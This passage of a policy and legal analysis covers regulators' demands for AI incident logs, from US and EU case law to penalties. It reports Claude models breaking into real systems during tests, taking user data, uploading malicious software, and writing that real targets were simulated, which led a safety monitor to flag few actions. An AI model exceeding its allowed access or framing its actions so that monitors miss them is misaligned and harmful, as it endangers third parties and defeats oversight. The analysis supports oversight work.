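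In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own test. An American state would have little power to make a British government body hand over its records. The state could ask Anthropic for any copies, but only the institute could confirm that they were complete.

### Removing personal data and secrets

The logs of a break-in by an AI agent may contain whatever the agent stole. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 found records of 433 users of a real company's application, downloaded their email addresses and retrieved chat histories. Logs can also contain passwords that work until the victim changes them. Software can find many email addresses and common types of password, but people have to check for less obvious details, such as a health problem mentioned in a chat.

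Removing a name can also change the evidence. In another incident, the internal research model stopped attacking a company after recognising its name. When Anthropic replayed the end of that run, the model stopped in 5.5% of replays with the real name and in none with an invented one. An investigator using a redacted log to test the model could conclude that it would never have stopped. The developer could avoid this by giving investigators the original under secure conditions and keeping the redacted copy for wider use, but it would have to prepare and check both.

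### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

*The New York Times v. OpenAI* shows how long a company and its opponents can spend deciding which logs the company must produce. It's a copyright case between private parties, not a safety investigation, but it involves the kind of customer records a regulator might want after an incident involving a public product.

In May 2024, news publishers asked OpenAI for ChatGPT conversations related to their articles. OpenAI (2025) explained in a court filing that it couldn't search for them directly. It compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where staff can see only a few details, such as the date. OpenAI would have had to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentioned The New York Times.

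The two sides spent the next year discussing a sample. In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers asked the court for 120 million before accepting the smaller number. In August the publishers sent a list of the conversations they wanted, and OpenAI started retrieving them and removing details that could identify users only after receiving it.

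In October the publishers demanded the entire sample, while OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the relevant conversations. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. OpenAI argued that handing over the rest would invade the privacy of millions of people for no good reason.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs in November 2025. OpenAI said it would comply while it continued to appeal (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). In December, Wang refused to reconsider (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, 20 months after the publishers' first request (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn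 over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

Wang had concluded that conversations without the publishers' material could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence that it used the articles lawfully. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she found the privacy risk acceptable because the sample was a tiny part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the publishers could use the material. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

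Disagreements about the size and use of the sample took up most of those 20 months, and OpenAI didn't begin processing the conversations until the sixteenth month. The publishers blamed OpenAI for some of the delay, saying it had broken an agreement to hand over the whole sample, which OpenAI denied. A regulator could save time by specifying a sample in its demand, but it would need to know how the company stores its logs to choose a sensible one. A safety investigator might also need different records. The 20 million conversations didn't include those of business customers or of developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, which is how many agents run.

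Run logs from an internal test should take much less time to produce, because they don't contain millions of customers' conversations and engineers may already have them in a searchable form.

### Explaining the cause

Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents, given on 30 July, lasted six weeks. The company described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intended. Claude had repeatedly described the real systems as part of a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that as the reason for the attacks.

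By 9 September the company had changed its mind and thought that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task. It also admitted that it should have been more careful about treating what Claude wrote as proof of what Claude believed.

The new explanation required experiments. Researchers took the computer responses that Claude Mythos 5 had received during its attack and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly said the system was real in only about 1% of its actions. Nobody could have supplied this comparison from existing files in July, whatever the deadline, because the researchers hadn't yet run the experiment.

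Anthropic published these findings 48 days after starting its review, but it couldn't identify a single root cause in the model's training and had studied the fourth incident only briefly. A developer can promise to report what it has learned by a fixed date, but not to have found the cause by then.

### Why a rerun may turn out differently

Running the incident again may not settle such questions. A language model normally chooses its words with some randomness, so the same version can act differently from the same starting point. Over a run of a thousand actions, an early difference can lead to a completely different outcome.

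In its July report, Anthropic presented it as encouraging that its most recent model, a research model, had stopped after recognising a real company. But in later replays of up to ten actions each, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time. If the replays are independent, an investigator who ran ten replays would have about a 57% chance (0.945^10) of never seeing the model stop, and would need 53 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

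Investigators may be unable to recreate the environment in which an incident happened. That model began looking for other targets after its practice machine shut down automatically at a 24-hour limit. The systems it then found belonged to real organisations, so investigators can't repeat the attack on them. Anthropic therefore used another Claude model to imitate the responses of outside systems in its longer replays, and acknowledged that the imitation was imperfect.

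The model under investigation may also notice that a simulation is fake. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise and ran Mythos 5 in it 150 times. The model did something severely harmful in 82% of the runs, but in each of those it had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. The result is worrying, but it doesn't show how often the model would do the same if it thought the victims were real. The software that ran the exercise was also designed to provoke bad behaviour.

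A rerun can still test a particular explanation. When researchers stated plainly that a server was on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped uploading malicious software to it. This suggests a clearer warning might have prevented that part of the attack. But investigators should ask for the number of attempts and every result, since a single rerun proves very little.

### Checking and signing the reply

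Before a company sends its reply, someone has to check each statement against the logs. Mistakes can appear late in the process. Anthropic corrected two details a day after its September report. It had written that a malicious package stayed on PyPI, a public library of Python software, for about 90 minutes, but the package was there for less than an hour. It had also written that the research model got into several neighbouring systems, but the model had entered only one. The July report was closer on both points, so comparing the two reports would have revealed the errors.

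A company answering an FTC demand for documents must provide a sworn certificate that it has produced everything covered by the demand that it possesses or controls. The person who signs a certificate like this often relies on assurances from several teams. On 30 July, an Anthropic employee could have sworn in good faith, but wrongly, that the company had found all the transcripts involving internet access. A careful signatory may therefore ask for another search just before the deadline, and the company must then review and redact any new transcripts as well.

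### Whether better tools shorten the work

AI can greatly reduce the time needed to search and sort logs. The 20 reviewers in the earlier estimate would have needed more than 38,000 working days, or about 150 years, to read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic gave to Claude. Anthropic completed its entire follow-up in less than seven weeks.

A developer can save even more time by detecting the incident as it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new monitors, some of which can halt a test when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Staff can use such an alert to identify which run to examine and when the problem began, then save the logs, model version and settings that day instead of searching for them months later.

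But logs can mislead AI reviewers. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 attack, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The attacking model had written that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as acceptable. When researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. With the research model, however, the monitor caught the attack only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. A company would therefore be wise to scan its logs both with and without the reasoning, and have people read a sample of the runs that neither scan flagged.

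Anthropic's researchers also relied heavily on AI to classify results and said they couldn't check every classification by hand. Regulators may not want to depend on one of a company's models to judge another. Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR with wide access to transcripts and staff. The first agreement ran for eight weeks and allowed an extension, so neither side seems to have expected AI tools to shorten an outside investigation to a few days.

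Better record-keeping would help with steps that a faster search can't. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. It distinguishes causes in the system itself, causes in its surroundings (such as a malicious instruction on a web page) and errors in how the agent understood its task. Anthropic's incidents involved both an open connection and a model that misread the evidence, so a complete transcript without the network settings would have explained only part of what happened.

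If a developer stored all of this with every run, it could probably hand over the records of a known incident within days. Explaining the incident would still take longer. Anthropic had the transcripts, the models and a large research staff, but its researchers still sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

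## Legal limits on how soon records can be demanded

A developer that cannot finish this work by the due date can ask the regulator for more time. If the regulator refuses, the developer has to persuade a court that the date is too early or the demand too broad. No court is known to have ruled on a demand arising from the 2026 incidents, so the law comes from older disputes, most of which the companies lost. Many of these disputes involved companies that sold salt, gas and cement.

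### The American test

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). In September 1947 the FTC gave salt producers 30 days to show that they were still obeying an earlier order on pricing and selling salt. It asked for a complete statement of their prices and terms of sale, with price lists and freight rates going back to January 1944. The producers' trade association and some of the companies sent satisfactory reports. Morton Salt and International Salt said only in general terms that they were complying and refused to give details because they doubted the FTC's power to ask for them.

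The Court sided with the FTC. It assumed for the sake of argument that the agency was on a "fishing expedition" with no evidence of a violation, and held that this made no difference. An agency may investigate because it suspects that a company is breaking the law, or just because it wants assurance that the company isn't. The demand is lawful if it meets three conditions:

- the inquiry is within the agency's authority
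- the demand is not too indefinite
- the information is reasonably relevant

None of these conditions mentions time. A deadline still has to be reasonable, because the U.S. Supreme Court had already held in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946) that the disclosure an agency seeks must not be unreasonable. In that case, a federal official wanted a newspaper publisher's records to check whether it was obeying the wage laws. The Court required no evidence of wrongdoing, only a lawful purpose, relevant documents and a description of those documents that was "adequate but not excessive".

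The two salt companies also lost because they had never asked the FTC for easier terms. The Court expects a company to seek reasonable conditions from the agency before going to a judge. The Court added that if the companies had objected to the terms, they would have offered evidence about the records and the cost. A developer that thinks a deadline is too short should therefore ask for a later one and explain why, even if it expects a refusal.

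Narrow requests are more likely to meet the three conditions. A demand for the logs of the July attack on Hugging Face would easily meet the second and third. Alabama's request for all materials on an unreleased model is easier to challenge, because much of that material may be irrelevant to a consumer protection case.

A court can also refuse to enforce a regulator's demand if the regulator explains its purpose badly. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to enforce a demand that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had sent to a college accreditor, because the bureau had described the conduct under investigation too vaguely for the court to judge whether the information was relevant.

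### What a company must prove about burden

The D.C. Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Texaco, Inc.* (1977) shows how much hardship a company has to prove. The American gas industry had reported a fall in its reserves, and the FTC wanted to know whether producers were colluding to understate them. In November 1971 it subpoenaed their estimates of Southern Louisiana reserves from 1962 to 1970, with the supporting data. Texaco had 42 days to respond.

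A trial judge limited much of the FTC's demand to three years and a random sample of 100 gas fields out of more than 200, and let the producers keep the documents at their own offices for the FTC to inspect. The D.C. Circuit reversed all of these changes. It held that a company must prove a demand is unreasonable, and that courts won't narrow one unless compliance "threatens to unduly disrupt or seriously hinder normal operations".

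The producers could not prove this. The subpoenas were broad, but the court attributed much of their breadth to the size of the companies. Mobil admitted that talks with FTC lawyers had already removed much of the work. Other producers had supplied the data without undue effort, which made it hard for the rest to argue that the task was unmanageable.

Objections to the expense of a subpoena usually fail because the company has not shown that complying would unduly disrupt or seriously threaten its normal operations. A case summary published by the FTC (2004) describes a chemical company that lost for this reason after estimating the cost of compliance at $400,000. OpenAI's search for other intrusions reportedly cost more than that every day, but the company would still have to explain what the search stopped it from doing. It would have a better argument if collecting the logs took engineers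 away from containing a break-in, because a delay would then protect the victims as well as the company.

A judge can test figures like the ones Tesla gave the road-safety regulator, but not a statement that the work will be "extremely burdensome." Such figures may also persuade the agency before a judge rules. In *FTC v. Rockefeller* (1977), a New York case about subpoenas to banks, the FTC narrowed some of its requests after the banks objected to the burden.

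These cases give little guidance on how many days are too few, because the FTC needs a court order to enforce a demand and the original date has usually passed by the time a judge rules. In *Texaco* the court gave the producers 90 days from its own decision, which came about five years after the date on the original subpoena. The court had limited the arguments a company could raise so that agencies could investigate quickly, but a company with weak objections could still gain far more time by going to court than it would have dared to ask for. Under some laws, though, it risks daily penalties while it waits.

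### European limits on volume and time

The European Commission's binding requests take effect without a court order. A company that objects must sue to annul the request, and the deadline still applies during the lawsuit unless a judge grants interim relief. The main rulings on these requests come from competition law, where the Commission has used them for decades.

In March 2011 the Commission sent cement makers a 94-page questionnaire, according to Willkie's *The Court of Justice annuls a request for information* (2016). The Commission gave them 12 weeks to answer the first ten sets of questions and two weeks for the eleventh. Fieldfisher's *Cement companies' info request appeals* reports that several companies asked for 18 weeks instead of 12, and that the Commission refused.

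The companies eventually won, though mainly because the Commission had explained its request poorly. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, annulled the request because the reasons were "excessively succinct, vague and generic". The Commission had been unclear about which products and countries were involved, so neither the companies nor the courts could judge whether it needed the information.

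Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's cement judgments* (2016) interprets the ruling as requiring a fuller explanation for a heavier request, although the Court did not directly criticise the Commission for asking so much. The necessary detail also depends on how far the investigation has progressed, according to Mondaq's *Court of Justice invalidates European Commission request for information in cartel investigation*. The Commission had inspected cement companies more than two years before it sent the questionnaire, and could have been much more precise by then.

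The most direct ruling on deadlines came earlier in the same dispute. In *Schwenk Zement v Commission* (2014), the General Court, the EU's lower court, found that two weeks was disproportionately short for the eleventh set of questions and annulled that part of the request. It upheld the rest, including the twelve-week deadline. The higher court later annulled the whole request because the reasons given for it were inadequate, so it did not have to decide whether two weeks was enough.

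The European Commission was investigating whether the American chipmaker Qualcomm had sold chips below cost to drive out a competitor. In 2017 it demanded detailed information from Qualcomm, even though it had already sent the company its provisional case. Qualcomm objected to the amount of work, some of which involved compiling old data in a new form. The General Court rejected its challenge in 2019, and the Court of Justice did so in 2021. A request could require a great deal of work and still be proportionate if the investigation needed the answers. The General Court also expected Qualcomm to have taken more care of its records once it knew about the investigation.

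### Personal data in Meta's documents

Meta raised a different objection, about privacy. In 2020 the Commission issued two decisions demanding internal documents from Meta's Irish company, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU court urged to reject Meta appeal* (2026). Meta had to find the documents by running search terms, some as ordinary as "big question", and complained that the results would include irrelevant files about employees' health and families.

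A judge granted Meta interim protection that October. The Commission then agreed to a virtual data room, a secure electronic space where a few officials could examine sensitive documents with Meta's lawyers present before adding any to the case file. Meta still had to produce the material, but it gained some control over who saw it and when.

The General Court upheld both requests in 2023. It ruled that Meta had not shown that the search terms were too broad or that the data room gave too little protection, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU court rejects Meta challenge against EU antitrust requests for information*. Meta said it had handed over more than a million documents since 2019.

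In February 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised the Court of Justice to dismiss Meta's appeals (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Eunews reported that, in his view, the Commission could request "mixed documents", which contain personal data alongside other information, without using the data room. His opinion did not bind the judges, but they usually follow such advice and were expected to rule within months (Foo, 2026, *EU court adviser rejects Meta's fight against EU antitrust demands for Facebook*).

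### How the European rulings would apply to the AI Act

Article 91 of the AI Act and the competition rules require a request to state almost the same things. Wolters Kluwer's *Limits on EU information requests in competition investigations* explains that a competition decision must also mention the right to court review. Article 91 has no such requirement, but a developer could probably still challenge a request made under it, because the request creates a legal duty that the Commission can enforce with fines.

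Under the cement ruling, a request that referred only to "recent safety incidents" and asked for everything about them would be vulnerable to challenge. The Commission would be much safer if it named the intrusion, the models involved and the duty it suspected the developer of breaching. Soon after an incident, the Commission may know very little, so a court would probably accept a short explanation. By the time the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions in November 2026, a court could reasonably have expected more detail.

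It is harder to predict how a court would rule on the length of a deadline. Article 13 of the Commission's procedural rules requires it to weigh everyone's interests when it sets a deadline, which gives a developer a basis for challenging a short one. But *Schwenk Zement* did not establish a minimum of two weeks for every request. The cement investigation was about past business conduct, whereas an AI developer's agents might still have access to other organisations' systems. That urgency could justify asking for existing logs within a few days, but it would be a weaker reason to demand a full explanation of the cause by then, since the victims can protect themselves without it.

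A developer that sues will rarely get a final ruling in time to help with the request. The cement companies waited almost five years. Interim relief is quicker, but the company must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. Exposure of private information can meet that test, as it did in Meta's case, but staff overtime almost certainly can't.

### Records a company may refuse to hand over

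These objections can delay or narrow a demand, but legal privilege lets a company withhold a document permanently. It protects confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice. In the United States, it covers a company's own lawyers as well as outside firms, and a related rule protects material that a company prepares for a lawsuit.

EU competition law gives legal advice less protection than US law does. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that privilege does not cover advice from in-house lawyers. Advice from outside lawyers is covered only if they are qualified in the European Economic Area. If the courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, OpenAI might have to give the Commission a memo by one of its in-house lawyers that it could withhold from the FTC.

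Privilege won't keep many run logs from investigators. A log exists because somebody ran a model, and a company cannot make it privileged by sending a copy to its lawyer. It is harder to tell whether privilege covers a report on the cause of an incident. After the bank Capital One had a data breach in 2019, its lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. An AI developer that wants to keep its legal analysis private would be wise to have engineers write a separate technical account.

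The right against self-incrimination helps companies even less. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in the salt case that companies have no such right under the Constitution. Individual employees may still refuse to give answers that could incriminate them. European companies have a limited right. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company supply facts and existing documents, even if they help to prove a violation, but cannot make it give answers that admit one.

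The *Orkem* rule affects how officials word their questions. The Commission could ask a developer how many agents reached the internet without permission and when staff first noticed. If the Commission asked why the developer had failed to assess the risk properly, the developer could object that any direct answer would admit the failure, but it would still have to hand over the risk assessment.

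### Trade secrets and foreign privacy law

Confidentiality is a much more common objection, but it usually changes only the conditions under which a company hands over records. Companies keep trade secrets from competitors, and a regulator can examine those secrets without competing with the company. Courts can therefore protect the company by limiting who sees a document and how they use it. If secrecy were a complete defence, companies could withhold their most important evidence from any investigation by marking it confidential.

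In *Texaco*, the trial judge required the FTC to get the court's permission before using confidential documents outside the investigation. The D.C. Circuit considered this excessive and instead required the FTC to give a company ten days' notice before showing such documents to outsiders, except consultants who had agreed to keep them secret. The company could then go to court if it thought a disclosure was improper.

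The Commission's procedural regulation under the AI Act works in a similar way once the Commission opens formal proceedings. Officials can set a deadline for a developer to justify each claim of secrecy and supply a redacted version with a short description of every deletion. If the developer misses it, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. A developer that marks 100,000 log files as secret therefore takes on a second large task, justifying those claims and redacting the files, which may have its own deadline.

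If the Commission rejects a company's claim of secrecy, it must warn the company and give it a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can adopt a decision that sets a disclosure date at least one week away. The Commission may also let a developer's outside lawyers and technical experts read other companies' documents without letting the developer itself see them.

These protections depend on the regulator's own security. A developer can reasonably insist that the regulator inspect model weights and unpatched software flaws at the developer's offices, but it has much less reason to refuse inspection altogether.

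Foreign privacy law can conflict more directly with a deadline, since an American demand and a European restriction may apply to the same log. In a 1987 case about the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale, the Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not stop an American court from ordering it. Judges should consider the foreign country's interests, how important the documents are and whether there is another way to get the information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data in response to foreign orders but allows them on some legal grounds.

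A developer can often avoid the conflict by removing the names of European users or by handing over the unaffected logs first. It would struggle to justify withholding the records of an internal hacking test just because a few of them contained email addresses.

### Demands as political retaliation

A company can also argue that the regulator is really trying to punish it for something it said. Media Matters for America, a nonprofit that monitors the American media, made this argument against the FTC. In November 2023 Media Matters reported that advertisements on the social network X had appeared beside antisemitic posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri issued demands that federal courts later blocked. In May 2025 the FTC also demanded information from the organisation, including its editorial methods, budgets and research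 data.

A company normally cannot challenge an FTC demand in court until the FTC goes to court to enforce it. Media Matters sued without waiting, and Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand on 15 August 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC had issued the demand 87 days earlier.

In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one in October against lifting the block on the FTC's demand while the agency appealed. The court explained that a recipient can sue early if a sweeping demand is already harming its freedom of speech. Media Matters had evidence that partners had stopped working with it and that it had held back from reporting on an FTC merger decision.

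To win such a case, a company must prove that the Constitution protected its speech, that the agency's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the agency acted because of the speech. The FTC disputed only the last point. The majority pointed to the breadth of the demand, hostile remarks by people who had since joined the FTC's staff, and public comments by its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, about investigating "progressives". The FTC had also failed to state what conduct it was investigating and which law applied, as the FTC Act requires.

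The majority stressed that these facts were unusual and that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles". Judge Justin Walker dissented, noting that the FTC had sent seventeen demands in an investigation of advertising boycotts. He found no statement about Media Matters by any FTC decision-maker before the investigation began.

The appeal ended without a final ruling. On 16 April 2026, three days after the judges heard argument, the FTC withdrew the demand, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the issue (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker). It also dropped similar demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others*, 2026). The court dismissed the appeal on 4 May (ACLU of D.C., *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). Media Matters (2026) called the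 outcome a complete victory and said the FTC had agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand.

The Supreme Court made it easier to challenge a demand for records before a court enforces it. On 29 April it ruled unanimously for First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a nonprofit from which New Jersey had demanded information about donors. The demand could deter donors even before a court enforced it, and that harm was enough to let the group sue, as Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*. The Court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether New Jersey's demand was lawful.

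OpenAI or Anthropic would struggle to use these rulings against the FTC's current investigation, even though Ferguson still leads the agency. The companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems, which gives the FTC an obvious reason to ask questions regardless of what the companies have said in public. Run logs also reveal little about protected speech. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* recounts that the newspaper publisher in that case also raised press freedom, and lost because the official wanted records about its compliance with wage law. A developer would have a better case if the FTC demanded its messages to journalists or its plans for opposing a bill.

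In the Media Matters order, the majority doubted that the general ten-year resolution the FTC had attached to its demand could replace a description of the suspected violation. The FTC's 2023 resolution on AI products also lasts ten years. It is narrower, but the agency would still be wise to describe the incident in each demand.

### A ten-day demand for run logs

Suppose a developer's agents break into a web-hosting company during a test. On Monday 7 December 2026, a regulator demands all run logs from the incident by Thursday 17 December. The developer knows of 700 runs that reached the victim's systems. Another 100,000 runs from the same series of tests had internet access, and nobody has checked them yet.

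| Part of the demand | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Original logs of the 700 known runs | Stands, with the ten-day deadline |
| Any relevant logs among the other 100,000 | Stands, but with a later date or an agreed search method |
| Personal data in the logs | Developer produces it under secure conditions or redacts it |
| Attack code and trade secrets in the logs | Developer produces them with limits on access and use |
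| Logs that an outside evaluator holds | Stands only for logs the developer has a right to obtain |
| Lawyers' notes on copies of the logs | Developer may withhold the notes but not the logs |

A US court would probably uphold the request for the 700 known logs if the investigation is within the regulator's authority, because the request is specific and plainly relevant. In the EU, the Commission would also have to explain which duty under the AI Act the logs would help it assess. Ten days is short, but the developer already has the files and only needs to copy them.

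The developer has a much better argument about the other 100,000 records. If a search flags 5% of them and each flagged record takes half an hour to read, reading them all would take 2,500 hours. A team of 20 people reading for six hours a day would need about 21 working days, and the deadline allows eight. The developer could use those figures to show a regulator or a judge that it cannot meet the deadline for this part of the demand, and could propose a later date.

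Redaction could make even the first part late. The same team could check the 700 known logs for personal data in about three working days if each log took half an hour, but it would need more than 23 if the runs were long and each log took four hours. A court would probably still hesitate to postpone everything, because investigators could start on the unredacted originals under secure conditions.

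## What happens when a deadline is missed

Suppose the developer in this example sends nothing by 17 December. If the FTC made the demand, the developer will owe a penalty only if a judge orders it to hand over the logs and it disobeys. If the European Commission made the demand, the Commission can start preparing a fine straight away.

A regulator that needs a court order to enforce a deadline may wait months for urgent records. But a company that risks a penalty from the first late day may give in to an unlawful demand, because challenging it in court could cost more than complying.

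### When a court order comes first

Under *§ 57b–1* of the U.S. Code, a company can appeal a final court order enforcing a civil investigative demand, and it faces punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the order.

Until 1980, refusing to obey an FTC subpoena was itself a crime. Congress then narrowed the offence to disobeying a court order to comply, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Offenses and penalties*. The punishment is a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Anyone who falsifies records or wilfully refuses to let the FTC inspect and copy them commits a separate offence, punishable by up to three years in prison. This offence doesn't require a court order, but prosecutors would struggle to prove wilful refusal against a company that was openly disputing the scope of a demand.

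A $5,000 fine would matter little to a large AI developer, but a judge can also set a daily contempt fine high enough that it is likely to force compliance. In February 2023, a federal judge gave Twitter a deadline to hand over data from Donald Trump's account that prosecutors had sought under a search warrant. The fine for missing it was $50,000 on the first day and doubled daily after that, so thirty days of delay would have cost more than $50 trillion. Twitter finished complying on the third day, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the resulting $350,000 fine.

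Prosecutors with a criminal warrant can usually get before a judge faster than the FTC can with a civil demand. The FTC's demand in *Texaco* took years to enforce. A company can therefore delay with little penalty until the judge rules, but not afterwards.

### When the missed date is enough

The FTC has a daily penalty for late special reports under section 6(b). Congress set the penalty at $100 a day in 1914. Inflation adjustments have raised it to $698, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

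The penalty begins only if the company is still late 30 days after the FTC notifies it of the default, and the government must sue to collect. For example, the companies that received the pricing orders of 28 October have until about 12 December to respond. If one of them missed that date and received a default notice on 14 December, it would owe nothing until 13 January.

The FTC probably can't use this penalty in its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. When it investigates unfair or deceptive practices, the law requires it to use civil investigative demands, which carry no daily penalty. It could charge far more if the investigation ended in a final order requiring a company to report incidents by set dates. Each violation of such an order costs up to $53,088, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost about $1.6 million.

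Under SB 53, California can penalise large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for missing the deadline to report a safety incident. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same 15 days to report an incident but face no penalty under this section for being late.

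The section doesn't make each late day a separate violation. The maximum penalty is therefore probably $1 million whether a report arrives one day late or 100 days late, although a court could treat the longer delay as more severe. When Governor Hochul announced New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she gave maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the European Commission can fine a very large platform or search engine up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover if it misses the date in a formal decision demanding information. The Commission can also impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each further day of delay.

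A platform can be fined up to 6% of its annual turnover for breaking its main duties. If withholding records led only to the 1% fine, a platform whose records proved a serious breach might do better to withhold them. But the daily payments, at 5% of daily turnover, would add up to 5% of annual turnover over a year. Together with the 1% fine, they could cost the platform as much as the maximum fine for the breach.

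### The AI Act's fines

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined if it intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if the provider refuses to give the Commission access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It also applies to breaches of the provider's main duties, so a provider can't lower its maximum fine by withholding records that might reveal such a breach.

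The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission imposes the fine itself and must show that the developer was at least negligent. If a developer gave an incomplete answer based on a search like Anthropic's in July 2026, the Commission would have to show that a more careful search would have found the rest. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

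The Act doesn't seem to provide any daily penalty for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules on the time limits for imposing and collecting penalties. But the regulation's explanation of those rules refers only to fines, as does Article 101 of the Act. The Commission can't use a procedural regulation to create a penalty that the Act doesn't contain, so the phrase is probably left over from the rules for another EU law.

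Delay can still raise the fine, which depends partly on how long the infringement lasted, according to Mondaq. A developer also can't wait out the five-year limit for imposing a fine, because the limit starts only when a continuing failure ends and pauses while a case about the Commission's decision is before the Court of Justice. The Commission can also reopen a case it closed based on incomplete or misleading information.

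The regulation also allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including an order keeping a model off the market. To impose them, the Commission needs initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A late reply would rarely be enough by itself, but it might be if the missing records concerned agents that still had access to other companies' servers. The regulation's stated legal basis covers model evaluations and the procedure for fines, so a developer could argue that the Commission had no authority to include interim measures in the regulation.

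A developer can also lose confidential treatment if it is late to justify its claims of secrecy or to identify business secrets in one of the Commission's own decisions. The Commission can withdraw this protection without finding negligence, and long before it could impose a fine. For a developer whose run logs describe unpatched security flaws, the loss of secrecy may be a better reason to meet the deadline than the fine.

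### Thirty days late

The table shows the most that a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could owe after 30 days of delay. It also includes the $7,000 a day that NHTSA charged General Motors (GM) in 2014. For the FTC special report, the 30 days begin after the grace period.

| Missed deadline | Who decides the penalty | Maximum for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | Federal judge, if the company disobeys a court order | Nothing before the order; no fixed limit on a contempt fine afterwards |
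| FTC special report | Federal court | $20,940 |
| NHTSA request, at GM's 2014 rate | NHTSA by agreement, or a federal court | $210,000 |
| SB 53 incident report | California court | $1 million |
| AI Act request about a model | European Commission | €600 million |
| Digital Services Act decision | European Commission | €200 million, plus about €82 million in daily payments |

Ignoring exchange rates, a company paying GM's daily rate would take about 235 years to reach the AI Act's €600 million ceiling. But that ceiling is for the worst case. The Commission has to set a proportionate fine, and a developer that sent most of its logs a month late would presumably pay much less than one that hid them. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under Article 101, so there are no past fines from which to estimate a typical amount.

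Fines under other laws have been far below their ceilings. The British communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine online services up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it fined the discussion board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring two requests for information. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million, less than half a percent of the company's turnover, for providing misleading information about its purchase of WhatsApp.

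### General Motors and the 107 questions

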